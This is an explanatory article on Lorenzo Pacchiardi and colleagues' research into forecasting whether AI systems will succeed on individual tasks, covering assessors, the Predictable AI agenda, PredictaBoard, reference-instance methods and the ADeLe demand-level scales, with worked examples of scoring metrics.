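# Lorenzo Pacchiardi's research on predicting when AI systems will succeed or fail

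## The case for predicting individual outcomes, and the agenda Pacchiardi joined (2022–2023)

Lorenzo Pacchiardi is a researcher at the University of Cambridge who works on forecasting whether a given AI system will succeed or fail at a given task. Developers usually report a system's average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. A score of 80% means the system answered 80% of those questions correctly, but a user cannot tell from it whether the system will handle a particular request, which may be far harder or easier than the typical test question. Pacchiardi and his colleagues try to make predictions for individual tasks, as part of a research agenda named Predictable AI, which a group based mainly in Valencia and Cambridge set out in 2022 and 2023.

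Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence* (2026), the journal version of that agenda, illustrate the problem with six imaginary self-driving systems. All six succeed on 62.5% of their journeys. System A's success depends mostly on how winding the road is, system B's mostly on how thick the fog is, and C's and D's on both. No simple rule based on bends and fog predicts when E and F will fail, and there may be no rule to find. A buyer who compared averages would rate all six equally, but a passenger about to cross a mountain in fog has good reason to avoid E and F, because the route and the weather don't help predict whether they will succeed.

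Each journey in this example is an *instance*, meaning one specific task given to an AI system. For a chatbot, an instance is a single prompt. A *validity indicator* is any measurable outcome that someone may want to predict, such as correctness or safety.

Some of the same researchers had already argued in the journal *Science* that aggregate metrics such as averages limit what anyone can understand about a system (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023, *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*). A year earlier, in *Training on the Test Set*, Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) had proposed a remedy called an *assessor*, a separate model that estimates the probability that an AI system will succeed on an instance. An assessor learns from old test results, which evaluators normally reduce to a percentage and then ignore. Each record pairs a description of a system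 and a description of an instance with the system's score. The three researchers wanted every deployed AI system to have its own assessor.

### Pacchiardi and the Cambridge project

Pacchiardi came to the subject from forecasting. On his own page he lists an Oxford doctorate in statistics and machine learning, with work on probabilistic forecasting and its uses in meteorology. One of his papers is about training generative networks with scoring rules, the same family of measures that researchers use to grade assessors. He also worked on detecting lies by language models, and on technical standards for the EU AI Act at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. In October 2023 he joined the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. There he is developing a framework for evaluating the capabilities of AI systems with Lucy Cheke, a Cambridge psychologist, and José Hernández-Orallo,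 the centre's director of research and a professor in Valencia.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues disclose in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026) that Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, supports Pacchiardi financially. OpenAI supports Hernández-Orallo's research through a grant to a Leverhulme Centre programme on predictable AI ecosystems. Many of the experiments in this line of work test OpenAI's models.

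The agenda predates Pacchiardi's arrival in Cambridge. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* received the manuscript on 2 October 2023, the month he started there, and put the final version online on 30 January 2026. Hernández-Orallo and Cheke are among the paper's fifteen authors, but Pacchiardi did not co-write the published version or the preprint, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

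### What the predictions are for

An operator who can reliably predict whether a system will succeed on each instance can act before it fails, by refusing the instance, passing it to a different system, or putting a person in charge. Zhou and colleagues describe a company that inspects each prompt to its model, predicts whether the answer would break the company's safety policy, and rejects the prompt if so. They also describe a data team with four language models at different prices. The team sends each job to the cheapest model likely to get it right, and rejects the job if no model is likely to. On this view, a flawed system can still be worth deploying if its operator can predict where it will fail.

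The older kinds of assurance do not give the operator that knowledge. Nobody can prove a general-purpose system correct, since there is no specification to check it against. A high average does not identify the individual failures, so a passenger in a car that is safe on 99.9% of journeys still does not know which journeys make up the other 0.1%. The assessor only has to forecast whether the car arrives safely, without forecasting the individual turns and braking points, many of which depend on drivers and pedestrians whose movements nobody can foresee.

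How much this improves safety depends on whether anyone can build assessors that predict harm, which Zhou and colleagues do not demonstrate. Their formalism covers both correctness and safety, since both are validity indicators. But all seven of their scenarios, most of which use real data, concern performance rather than harm. They predict whether an agent completes a task, whether a language model answers correctly, or how low a model's test loss will fall. Harmful outcomes are often rarer than wrong answers and harder to label, so a good assessor of correctness does not guarantee a good assessor of safety. A rejection rule also needs calibrated probabilities. If the assessor estimates a 1% risk when the true risk is 5%, a threshold of 2% lets the instance through.

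The agenda links predictability to trust, liability, control and alignment. Passengers can trust a car whose software they do not understand if they can judge from the weather and the road whether it will cope. Liability for damage depends on whether the risk was foreseeable, which the agenda defines as whether any diligent method available could have foreseen it. (It would follow that better assessors make deployers liable for more harms.) Control suffers when a human driver has to take over in difficult conditions but cannot tell in time that they are coming. The example for alignment is a passenger who asks for the shortest way home after a heavy dinner, when the winding road would make them sick. A forecast of whether the journey will go well therefore has to account for the user as well as the road.

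The link to control seems the strongest of these, because oversight is almost useless without warning. The link to alignment is weaker, because a forecast that a passenger will hate the route is useful but does not change the system's objective.

### Defining unpredictability

Comparing the predictability of two systems requires a way to score forecasts. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Perfect forecasts score 0. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

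Zhou and colleagues define the unpredictability of a situation as the lowest expected loss that any predictor can reach within a family of limited budget:

$$\mathbb{Q}(p,\mathcal{E},\mathcal{F}_b)=\min_{\hat p\,\in\,\mathcal{F}_b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,S(\hat p(V\mid i,s,u),\,v)\,\big]$$

Here $i$, $s$ and $u$ are an instance, a system and a user, drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{E}$ of cases that matter. The outcome $v$ follows the true probabilities $p$, and $\hat p$ is the predictor's forecast of that outcome. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. $\mathcal{F}_b$ is the family of predictors that someone can build and run within budget $b$. In the driving example, the budget could be the number of features in a simple statistical model. Car A's unpredictability is low with one feature, C and D require two, and E and F stay unpredictable under any small model of this kind.

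So a system's predictability is relative to a stream of inputs, an outcome and a class of predictors. Researchers can't observe the minimum in the formula, so they train an assessor and measure its loss, which gives an upper limit on that minimum, within sampling error. If the loss is high, the system may be erratic, or the researchers may have picked the wrong features.

Even the best possible predictor cannot eliminate all of the loss. Suppose a system succeeds on a certain kind of instance with probability 0.7, and no further information would improve the prediction. The ideal forecast is then 0.7. The squared error is $(0.7-1)^2=0.09$ when the system succeeds and $(0.7-0)^2=0.49$ when it fails, so the expected Brier score is $0.7\times0.09+0.3\times0.49=0.21$. In general, the expected score for a success probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when $p=0.5$ and falls towards zero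 as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Statisticians call this irreducible part aleatoric uncertainty. A better assessor can remove only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing information or a weak model.

Because the floor changes with the success rate, a Brier score means little by itself, so researchers also report other measures. *AUROC* is the probability that the assessor gives a randomly chosen success a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the instances that an assessor puts at 70%, about 70% should succeed. *Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) includes a small Google model that got about 5% of its tasks right. The assessor's Brier score on this model was an excellent 0.022, but its AUROC was a poor 0.636. Forecasting failure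 was easy because the model failed nearly every task, but the assessor was not much good at picking out the few successes.

In the extreme case, this becomes an objection to the whole agenda, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable and nobody wants one. Zhou and colleagues accept the point and answer that predictability has to be traded off against validity. They define the *validity envelope* as the largest part of the input distribution on which the system's expected validity stays above one limit and the prediction loss stays below another. If any validity is required, a system that always fails has an empty envelope, however predictable it is. They also plot systems by accuracy and predictability together. In the AnimalAI Olympics, a contest for agents in simulated navigation tasks, the entrant Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much less predictable,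 and Zhou and colleagues suggest that a user could reasonably prefer Juohmaru.

This answers the objection but leaves open how much accuracy to give up for predictability. The paper argues that more predictable systems are preferable, all else being equal, which is hard to deny. It also makes the much stronger claim that predictability should take priority over performance. The right balance depends on how bad a failure or a refusal would be, which varies from one deployment to the next.

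Making systems simpler does not settle it either. Zhou and colleagues imagine a classifier that sends every customer complaint to the same one of five departments. Anyone can foresee its output. To foresee which complaints it will route correctly, though, one has to work out where each complaint belongs, and that is the original problem over again. (Their figures for this example look mistaken. They cap at 70% the accuracy with which anyone can predict the classifier's successes, but it is right on only 15% of complaints, so a predictor that answered "wrong" every time would be right on 85%.)

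### People, the system itself, or an assessor

People make such predictions whenever they decide what is worth asking a chatbot, but they do it badly. Zhou and colleagues describe work by Dreyfuss and Raux, who ran two controlled online experiments and a field test with a parenting chatbot. Participants judged the AI as they would judge a person. They distrusted it after one mistake on a question they thought easy and trusted it too much after one success on a hard question. Their forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.25, the same as answering "fifty-fifty" every time, compared with 0.15 for a calibrated predictor. Participants then tended to give the AI every task or none.

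An earlier study cited in the agenda found that human ratings of a question's difficulty predicted whether language models would answer it correctly, but that people made little use of difficulty when they had to spot the models' errors.

A system can also estimate its own chances of success, since many models attach probabilities to their outputs. These self-estimates can be very good. But a language model usually assigns probabilities to the next fragment of text, so the user has to run the model, and pay for it, before learning that the answer is doubtful. Training on human preferences has also significantly degraded the calibration of some language models. And if a system has to both perform well and report accurately on its own performance, those two goals may conflict.

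An external assessor avoids these difficulties, but it needs a lot of instance-by-instance test results, which developers often do not publish. It can learn from the results of many systems at once, and its builders can train it to predict any outcome they can label. It can also be *anticipative*, meaning it gives its estimate before the AI system runs on the instance. Checking an answer afterwards is easier, but by then an agent's actions may already have caused harm.

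Results from the AnimalAI contest show how much an assessor improves on an average. Using each agent's average success rate as the forecast for every task gave a Brier score of 0.176. Adding three features of the task (the size of the reward, its distance and its position) lowered the score to 0.154, and using all the features lowered it to 0.148. The improvement was smaller than the rhetoric against averages might suggest, because the agent's track record already contained much of what could be known about the outcome.

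### The 2022 study of GPT-3

Zhou and colleagues presented *Reject Before You Run* as, to their knowledge, the first analysis of assessors for language. They wanted to avoid paying for answers that would be wrong, since GPT-3 Davinci, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, cost 6 cents per 750 words.

The tasks were data wrangling, which means converting dates, names, phone numbers and similar data into a standard format. The researchers collected about 146,000 results from four sizes of GPT-3 and 86,000 from 22 Google models, with between zero and ten worked examples in the prompt. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the target exactly. The assessor was a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, and was much smaller than the models whose success it predicted. Its only inputs were the number of worked examples, facts about the model such as its size, and simple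 yes-or-no features of the text, such as whether a string contains an @ sign or starts with a digit. The researchers put every version of an instance in either the training data or the test data, so that the assessor could not train on another model's result for a test item.

The models' own confidence predicted success better than the assessor did on all four GPT-3 models. On Davinci, the model's confidence had a Brier score of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.944, against 0.125 and 0.917 for the assessor. Davinci averaged 69% on these tasks, so predicting a 69% chance of success for every prompt would give a Brier score of roughly 0.21. The assessor took little compute and did not run GPT-3, yet it achieved most of the improvement over this baseline that GPT-3's own confidence did.

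The team then tried refusing every instance to which the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers, raising accuracy on the accepted instances from 55.2% to 69.2%. In a batch of a thousand requests, the rule would refuse about 214, of which about 8 would have succeeded. That is close to 4%, so the assessor's estimates for these requests were too low. Of the 786 accepted requests, about 242 would still fail. The rule suits an operator interested in saving money, because it filters out many requests that would fail while losing few correct answers. An operator worried about safety would have to set the threshold far higher and lose many more correct answers.

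GPT-3 is long obsolete, and the study covers one narrow family of tasks. It also tested the assessor only *in distribution*, on instances like those in its training data. Performance *out of distribution*, on different kinds of instances, matters more for deployment because users also bring tasks that evaluators did not anticipate.

The agenda in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* is much broader than studies like this one. Its subjects range from how one system will handle a single query to where the whole field will stand in several years, and include the performance of models not yet trained and users' long-term dependence on chatbots. Pacchiardi's experiments concern only single instances, and use external predictors that give their estimates before the system runs. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) applies the assessor to a newly released language model for which only a small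 set of test results is available. Later work in the programme bases its predictions on measured abilities and task demands, and his 2026 paper with Paskov and others studies systems that keep changing after release.

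## Predicting success from the text of the prompt (2024–early 2025)

The simplest assessor predicts whether one language model will succeed from the text of the prompt alone. In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo build one from a log of the model's test results, with correct answers marked as 1 and wrong answers as 0. They convert each prompt into numbers, usually an *embedding*, which is a list of numbers that a separate neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then train a classifier to predict the outcome from the embedding. Given a new prompt, the classifier returns the probability that the language model will answer correctly.

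Write $f(p_i)$ for the numbers computed from prompt $p_i$, $z_i$ for the recorded outcome, and $h_\varphi$ for a classifier with adjustable parameters $\varphi$. Training means finding the parameters that minimise

$$\sum_i \ell\big(h_\varphi(f(p_i)),\,z_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the forecast moves away from the outcome. The three researchers tried logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the numbers into a probability, and XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. They kept part of the log out of training to choose between the classifiers, and a further part to test the choice. They also tried simpler features, such as word frequencies. OpenAI's embeddings usually gave the best forecasts on familiar kinds of prompt, and the first 1,024 of their 3,072 numbers were enough.

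### One assessor for many models

An assessor built this way works only for the model whose logged results it was trained on. OpenAI retires old versions of its models as it releases new ones, and cheap fine-tuning has produced many open models. Each new model would have to answer thousands of test questions before anyone could train an assessor for it. A single assessor could cover many models if its input included facts about each one, such as the number of parameters, as in the 2022 study of GPT-3, but companies often keep those facts secret.

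*100 instances is all you need* (September 2024) instead describes each model by its results on the same 100 or so questions, the *reference instances*, recorded as a string of ones and zeros. A *generic assessor* takes this string together with the features of a prompt, so $h_\varphi(f(p))$ becomes $h_\varphi(g(m), f(p))$, where $g(m)$ is the string for model $m$. The researchers train the assessor once, on models that have already answered the whole test set. When a new model comes out, they run it on the reference instances and can then forecast its success on any other prompt.

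The embedding was often less useful here than a list of scores for the new prompt's similarity to each reference instance. The classifier can combine each score with the model's result on that instance. If a new prompt closely resembles reference question 37, and the model got question 37 right, the classifier can predict a higher chance of success.

The researchers tested the method on two collections. They took 4,285 instances from HELM-Lite, a Stanford benchmark suite, in subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics, with published results for 30 models. They assembled the other collection, KindsOfReasoning, from 22 existing datasets. It has 37,529 instances of logical, causal, spatial, arithmetic and other reasoning, and they ran 14 OpenAI models on all of them, the latest being a GPT-4 version from January 2024. They deliberately chose test models unlike those the assessor had trained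 on. On KindsOfReasoning, the assessor trained on the results of eight earlier OpenAI models and had to predict the results of four versions of GPT-4. On HELM-Lite, it had to predict the results of Anthropic and Meta models without having trained on any model from either company.

In distribution, assessors built for each model separately always had a higher AUROC than the generic assessor, but generally by a small margin. On KindsOfReasoning, the model-specific assessors used 26,270 graded answers from each version of GPT-4, while the generic assessor used about 100. The generic assessor also matched or beat two simpler methods in almost every case. One trained only on the new model's 100 results, and the other pooled the old models' results as if they all came from one model.

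The researchers tried six ways of selecting informative reference questions, by grouping similar instances or looking for hidden factors behind the results, but choosing questions at random worked about as well. Even 100 questions may be more than necessary, since forecasts for the validation models were best with around 30 in a supplementary test of one selection method.

All these comparisons use AUROC, which depends only on how the assessor ranks the instances, so the study does not test calibration. As the researchers point out, an assessor that gave every success a probability of 0.51 and every failure 0.49 would get a perfect AUROC of 1.

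### Why the forecasts get worse on unfamiliar tasks

The researchers tested the assessors out of distribution by removing whole kinds of task from the training data. For instance, an assessor might train on everything except causal reasoning and then forecast results on causal reasoning. The forecasts generally got worse. Even the model-specific assessors did poorly on some of the seven splits, although on KindsOfReasoning they had trained on more than 20,000 answers from the model they were forecasting. The assessors kept some predictive power on arithmetic and on a HELM-Lite split of common-sense, medical and other exam questions.

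The generic assessor also lost its advantage. At least one of the simpler methods beat it on four of the seven splits, probably because the assessor had fitted the training tasks too closely. With randomly chosen reference questions, its AUROC on arithmetic fell below 0.4, which is worse than guessing. The finding that random reference questions are good enough is therefore safest for tasks similar to those in training.

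*100 instances is all you need* offers two explanations for the fall. The embeddings may lack the information that determines success, or these models may be predictable only up to a point on unfamiliar tasks, because their answers are partly random. The abstract leans towards the second explanation, concluding that "the inherent predictability of LLMs is low".

The experiments support the explanation about features more than the one about randomness. The researchers ran their models at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from the answers. A model's answers to causal questions are also just as random whether or not its assessor trained on such questions, so randomness cannot explain why the forecasts get worse when those questions are removed from the training data. The choice of features matters too. OpenAI's embeddings beat simpler word vectors in distribution but often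 did worse than them out of distribution.

The models could still be hard to predict because their failures follow no pattern that carries over from one kind of task to another, even if each model gives the same answer every time. The only way to distinguish this from poor features is to try better ones, as the programme's later predictors do by using ratings of what each task demands.

A language model can do well on one task and poorly on a closely related one. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, asked language models to predict the value in one column of a table from the other values in the row, using 31 tables on subjects such as finance and medicine. For GPT-4o-mini, differences between tables accounted for only 19% of the variation in performance. The rest was between columns of the same table, so a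 good result on one column was a poor guide to the next. Much of this apparent unpredictability arose because some columns are harder for any method. When the researchers allowed for this by comparing the model with a classifier trained on labelled data, the share of variation between tables rose to 53%.

### PredictaBoard

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) scores a model and an assessor as a pair, because a weakness in either one lets errors through when they are deployed together. The benchmark provides question-by-question results for 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Researchers can try to improve the score with a better assessor or a more predictable model.

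To illustrate the scoring, suppose an assessor ranks ten prompts from most to least likely to succeed, and the model's results, in that order, are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. The operator accepts prompts from the top of the ranking and rejects the rest.

| Prompts accepted | Correct answers | Accuracy on accepted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 7 | 5 | 71% |
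| 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 9 | 6 | 67% |
| 10 | 6 | 60% |

The *accuracy-rejection curve* plots this accuracy against the share of prompts rejected. The *predictably valid region* is the largest share of prompts the operator can accept while keeping their error rate within a chosen limit. With a limit of 20%, the operator can accept six prompts, so the region is 60%. With a limit of 10%, it shrinks to 40% because the fifth prompt in the ranking is a failure.

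A model with higher average accuracy can have a much smaller region. Suppose another model gets seven of the ten prompts right, but in its assessor's ranking the results are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1. Under either limit, the operator can accept only the first prompt, so the region is 10%.

The region slightly overstates the assessor's performance, because the scorer picks the best cut-off with the outcomes already known. An operator has to set the cut-off using old results and hope that new prompts are similar. Like AUROC, the region depends only on the ranking, so it does not test calibration.

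Pacchiardi and his co-authors tested 492 pairs, using baseline assessors based on various text embeddings. The best AUROC was near 0.7, considerably lower than the 0.875 of the illustrative assessor that ranked the ten prompts in the table. On MMLU-Pro, the best pairs did well when the required accuracy was 80%, but their regions shrank sharply when it rose to 90% and 95%. The leading pairs consistently included models with high average accuracy, though their order changed with the required accuracy.

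The good results at 80% are partly due to the models' accuracy. If a model answers 80% of all questions correctly, the operator can accept every answer and meet that requirement without an assessor. The stricter requirements test the assessor better because it has to identify the failures.

The regions were even smaller when assessors trained on MMLU-Pro forecast results on BIG-Bench Hard. Different pairs also performed best, so the assessor that does best on familiar prompts may not transfer best. The two sets of results are not fully comparable because GPT-4o has results only on MMLU-Pro.

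These results are discouraging for high-stakes use. An error rate of 5% is far too high for prescribing drugs, and the baseline assessors already struggled to meet it on exam questions that resembled their training data. An operator who could tolerate only one error in a thousand would probably have to reject nearly everything. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 accepted prompts without a single error. *PredictaBoard* warns against over-reliance on assessors, and the results on BIG-Bench Hard support that warning. People who stop checking answers because an assessor worked well last month risk missing errors when users start to send a different kind of request.

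The models in both studies are old, and the exact figures will not hold for current models. A newer model with a higher average score would have a larger region at the same limit even if its failures were no easier to predict, so a fair test of today's models needs stricter limits.

Good forecasts on a benchmark may also reflect flaws in the benchmark. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language. The paper found that single words and word pairs in the prompt predict the correct answers on several multiple-choice benchmarks, and that some families of models may rely on these cues. An assessor trained on those benchmarks may be forecasting where the cues work, which doesn't help with prompts that lack them.

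### Models that predict their own success

External assessors are needed because models have so far been overconfident when forecasting their own success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them, and every model overestimated its success rate. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) found that newer models were still overconfident when asked for estimates before tasks in a computer terminal. On one benchmark the overestimate ranged from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 to 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder benchmark all the models lowered their estimates, but their success rates fell further, and these gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

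If a model overestimates its chance of success by a steady amount, an operator could correct the estimate by subtracting that amount. The model's ability to separate the tasks it will solve from the ones it will fail matters more, and less overconfident models are not always better at this. In the Python study, the more capable Claude models tended to be less overconfident, yet most Claude models had a lower AUROC (a measure of this ability) than several Llama and GPT models.

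*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested whether a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks, by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's success on exam questions. Neither had an advantage in predicting its own success. When the models could see the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, so the strength of the predictor mattered more than which model had produced the answers.

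*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a similar result for models' behaviour on evaluations. When models were given a record of their own past behaviour, their predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at only 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records reached 0.28. This supports using an external assessor and describing a model by its past results.

The best evidence for self-prediction comes from *RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026), in which eleven models predicted, before answering, whether a judge model would grade their response "great", "ok" or "bad". Reasoning models often predicted their grades better than the other models did, while small models typically did no better than random guessing. The small models improved a great deal when the prompt included a "report card" with their most common grade on each dataset, and fine-tuning helped about as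 much. But a model whose card shows mostly "bad" on competition mathematics can predict "bad" for every such problem and usually be right, without identifying the few it will solve. The report card is also an external record, much like the string of reference results.

*PredictaBoard* allows assessors to use a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. These may contain information that a general-purpose embedding lacks, but outsiders cannot get them for most commercial models.

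### What the answer adds

*PredictaBoard* does not let assessors use the model's answer, so that they can make forecasts without running the model and before an agent acts. This excludes useful evidence, because the 2022 study of GPT-3 found that a model's outputs carry a lot of information about whether they are right.

Asking a model how sure it is reveals little about whether it will succeed. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between models' confidence in their correct answers and in their wrong ones. Ren and colleagues found that a model's rating of its own skill was a comparatively poor guide to which prediction tasks it would do well, but that the distribution of its predictions, such as how widely they varied from row to row, was a strong guide. Measuring that distribution requires running the model, but not knowing the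 correct answers.

*Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (Hsu, Braylan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to summaries, translations, code and other long answers. Pacchiardi's assessors predict only whether an answer is right or wrong, which suits exam questions but not summaries that are accurate yet incomplete. Hsu and colleagues predict a continuous score for each aspect of quality. They have a model answer each prompt three times, measure how well the answers agree, and fit a regression that predicts the score from that agreement. The typical error averaged 0.14 on scales that mostly run from 0 to 1, and about 16 graded examples were enough to train the regression.

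The errors in that average varied widely between tasks. The error was only 0.02 for the fluency of summaries, but fluency scores vary so little that a constant guess would do nearly as well. It was 0.36 for whether a function call was correct, which an operator would care about more. The method also requires three answers to every prompt, while an anticipative assessor requires none. Hsu and colleagues argue that predicting before the model answers is harder and unnecessary for their uses. They did not run an anticipative assessor on the same tasks, so their results do not show how much accuracy an operator loses by deciding before the model runs.

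## Predicting success from measured abilities and task demands (2025–2026)

The assessors in *PredictaBoard* and *100 instances is all you need* learn from the text of the prompt, and their forecasts get worse on kinds of task missing from their training data. This is probably in part because wording is a poor guide to difficulty. "What is 17 + 25?" and "What is the 1,725th prime number?" look alike, but the second is much harder. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead describe each task by the abilities and knowledge it demands. They use the same scales for every task, so an assessor trained on chemistry and law questions can apply what it learned to a history question.

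Pacchiardi is the second of the preprint's 25 authors, after Lexin Zhou, who also led the 2022 study of GPT-3. Hernández-Orallo is the corresponding author. *Nature* published the final version on 1 April 2026.

### Scoring what a task demands

The method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), starts from 18 rubrics. Each rubric describes tasks at every level of one demand, from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high), with three examples per level. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday facts.

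The other two cover what makes a task harder without requiring more skill. *Atypicality* is how unlikely the task is to have appeared online or in textbooks, where a model could have memorised it. *Volume* reflects how long a competent person would need to finish. Ten simple additions have a higher volume than one, but require the same level of quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number, *unguessability*, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

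The researchers want a level to mean the same thing on every scale, so they define an item's level as the smallest number $l$ for which a random group of $10^l$ people (1,000 people for level 3) would have at least a 95% chance of including someone who answers correctly. (The preprint has "highest" instead of "smallest", apparently by mistake, since any larger group would also qualify.) For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 roughly match elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. They set these levels from education statistics and a rule of thumb rather than by testing people on the items, so the link to human populations is approximate.

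OpenAI's GPT-4o scores each instance on each dimension, using the rubric and reasoning step by step before giving a whole number from 0 to 5. The scores do not depend on the tested model's answer, so the method is anticipative. But scoring one new prompt takes 18 calls to GPT-4o, which may cost more than running the tested model.

Zhou and colleagues scored 16,108 instances from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, on subjects including chemistry, law, olympiad mathematics and reasoning about dates. They then ran 15 language models on every instance. The weakest, OpenAI's Babbage-002, got 10% right, and the strongest, the reasoning model o1 from December 2024, got 84%. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the answers against the official solutions, and 98 of 100 gradings checked by hand were correct.

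The researchers started with 21,996 instances and dropped about a quarter, mostly because GPT-4o rated a question as ambiguous, subjective or wrongly labelled, or because the two graders disagreed. This filtering removes noise that would otherwise make every assessor look worse, but it also makes the test easier than deployment, where users often send ambiguous requests.

The scores show what a benchmark requires even before anyone tests a model on it. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but its questions also demand a lot of several other abilities, so a model could fail them without being bad at logic. TimeQA, a test of reasoning about time, covers such a narrow range of difficulty that it can hardly distinguish a good model from a slightly better one.

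### From demand levels to an ability profile

To measure one of a model's abilities, the researchers plot its success rate against the demand level on that scale. A question can also be hard for some other reason, so at each level they keep only the questions whose other demands are no higher. At level 3 of natural-science knowledge, for instance, they leave out a question that also needs level-5 mathematics. They then fit a logistic curve, which falls from high success at low demand to low success at high demand:

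$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,k(d-a)}}$$

Here $d$ is the demand level, $k$ sets how steeply the curve falls, and the ability $a$ is the demand at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose an invented model has a slope of 2 and an ability of 3.5 in logical reasoning. At demand 2.5 the exponent is $2\times(2.5-3.5)=-2$, so the chance of success is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 88%. At demand 3.5 it is 50%, and at demand 4.5 it is about 12%. An ability of 3.5 therefore doesn't mean the model can reliably solve everything up to level 3.5.

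Zhou and colleagues describe ability as this halfway point but compute it as the area under the curve from demand 0 upwards. They prefer the area partly because it can never be negative. For the invented model, both come to 3.5, but they differ for weak models with flat curves. With a slope of 0.5 and a halfway point of 1, the area would be about 1.9, so the reported ability would overstate the level at which the model succeeds half the time.

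The researchers repeat this for all 18 dimensions to get an *ability profile*. Its main advantage over an average score is that it depends much less on which questions are in the test. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge and gets 62% of the relevant questions right. If someone added hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions, its average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same.

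Ability scores above 5 are less reliable because the questions stop at level 5+. The fit also gives half its total weight to an assumption that every model's success rate falls to zero by level 20, so a score of 7 is an extrapolation that depends heavily on that assumption.

Larger models scored higher on knowledge, while reasoning models such as o1 gained most in logic, mathematics, identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. The gain in understanding other minds is based on only about 300 questions.

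The profiles may also explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a post about the *Nature* version, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another because the second is more demanding. The scales can account for such conflicting scores, but researchers also disagree about whether correct answers come from reasoning or from memorised patterns, and a success rate alone cannot settle that. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) therefore seems to go too far in describing the debate as resolved.

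### How well the forecasts work

A model's ability profile allows a rough forecast. If its abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. But the paper evaluates forecasts from an assessor, a random forest trained separately for each language model. Its inputs are the task's 18 demand levels and unguessability score. It learns from the model's past results which combinations of demands lead to failure, and doesn't use the ability profile. Good forecasts are therefore evidence that the demand levels are useful, but only indirect evidence that the ability scores are right.

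Zhou and colleagues compared the demand-based assessor, a random forest, with two assessors that use the text of the question. One was also a random forest, but used averaged word vectors from GloVe, an older set. The other was Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model fine-tuned to predict success. Fine-tuning took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each tested model, while training the demand-based assessor took four seconds on a laptop chip once the demand scores existed.

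They measured calibration by *expected calibration error*. To compute it, they sorted the forecasts into ten bands by probability, found the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more forecasts. An error of 0.01 means the forecasts are off by about one percentage point on average. The table gives AUROC first and calibration error second, both averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

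| Test questions | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.840 / 0.043 |
| Held-out tasks | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.788 / 0.075 |
| Held-out benchmarks | 0.747 / 0.037 | 0.480 / 0.114 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the demand-based assessor is no better than the fine-tuned model at ranking successes above failures, but it is much better calibrated. On unfamiliar tasks, it also ranks better than the fine-tuned model. When the researchers held out whole benchmarks, its AUROC fell by 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the fine-tuned model and 0.33 for the embedding-based assessor, which ended up slightly worse than guessing.

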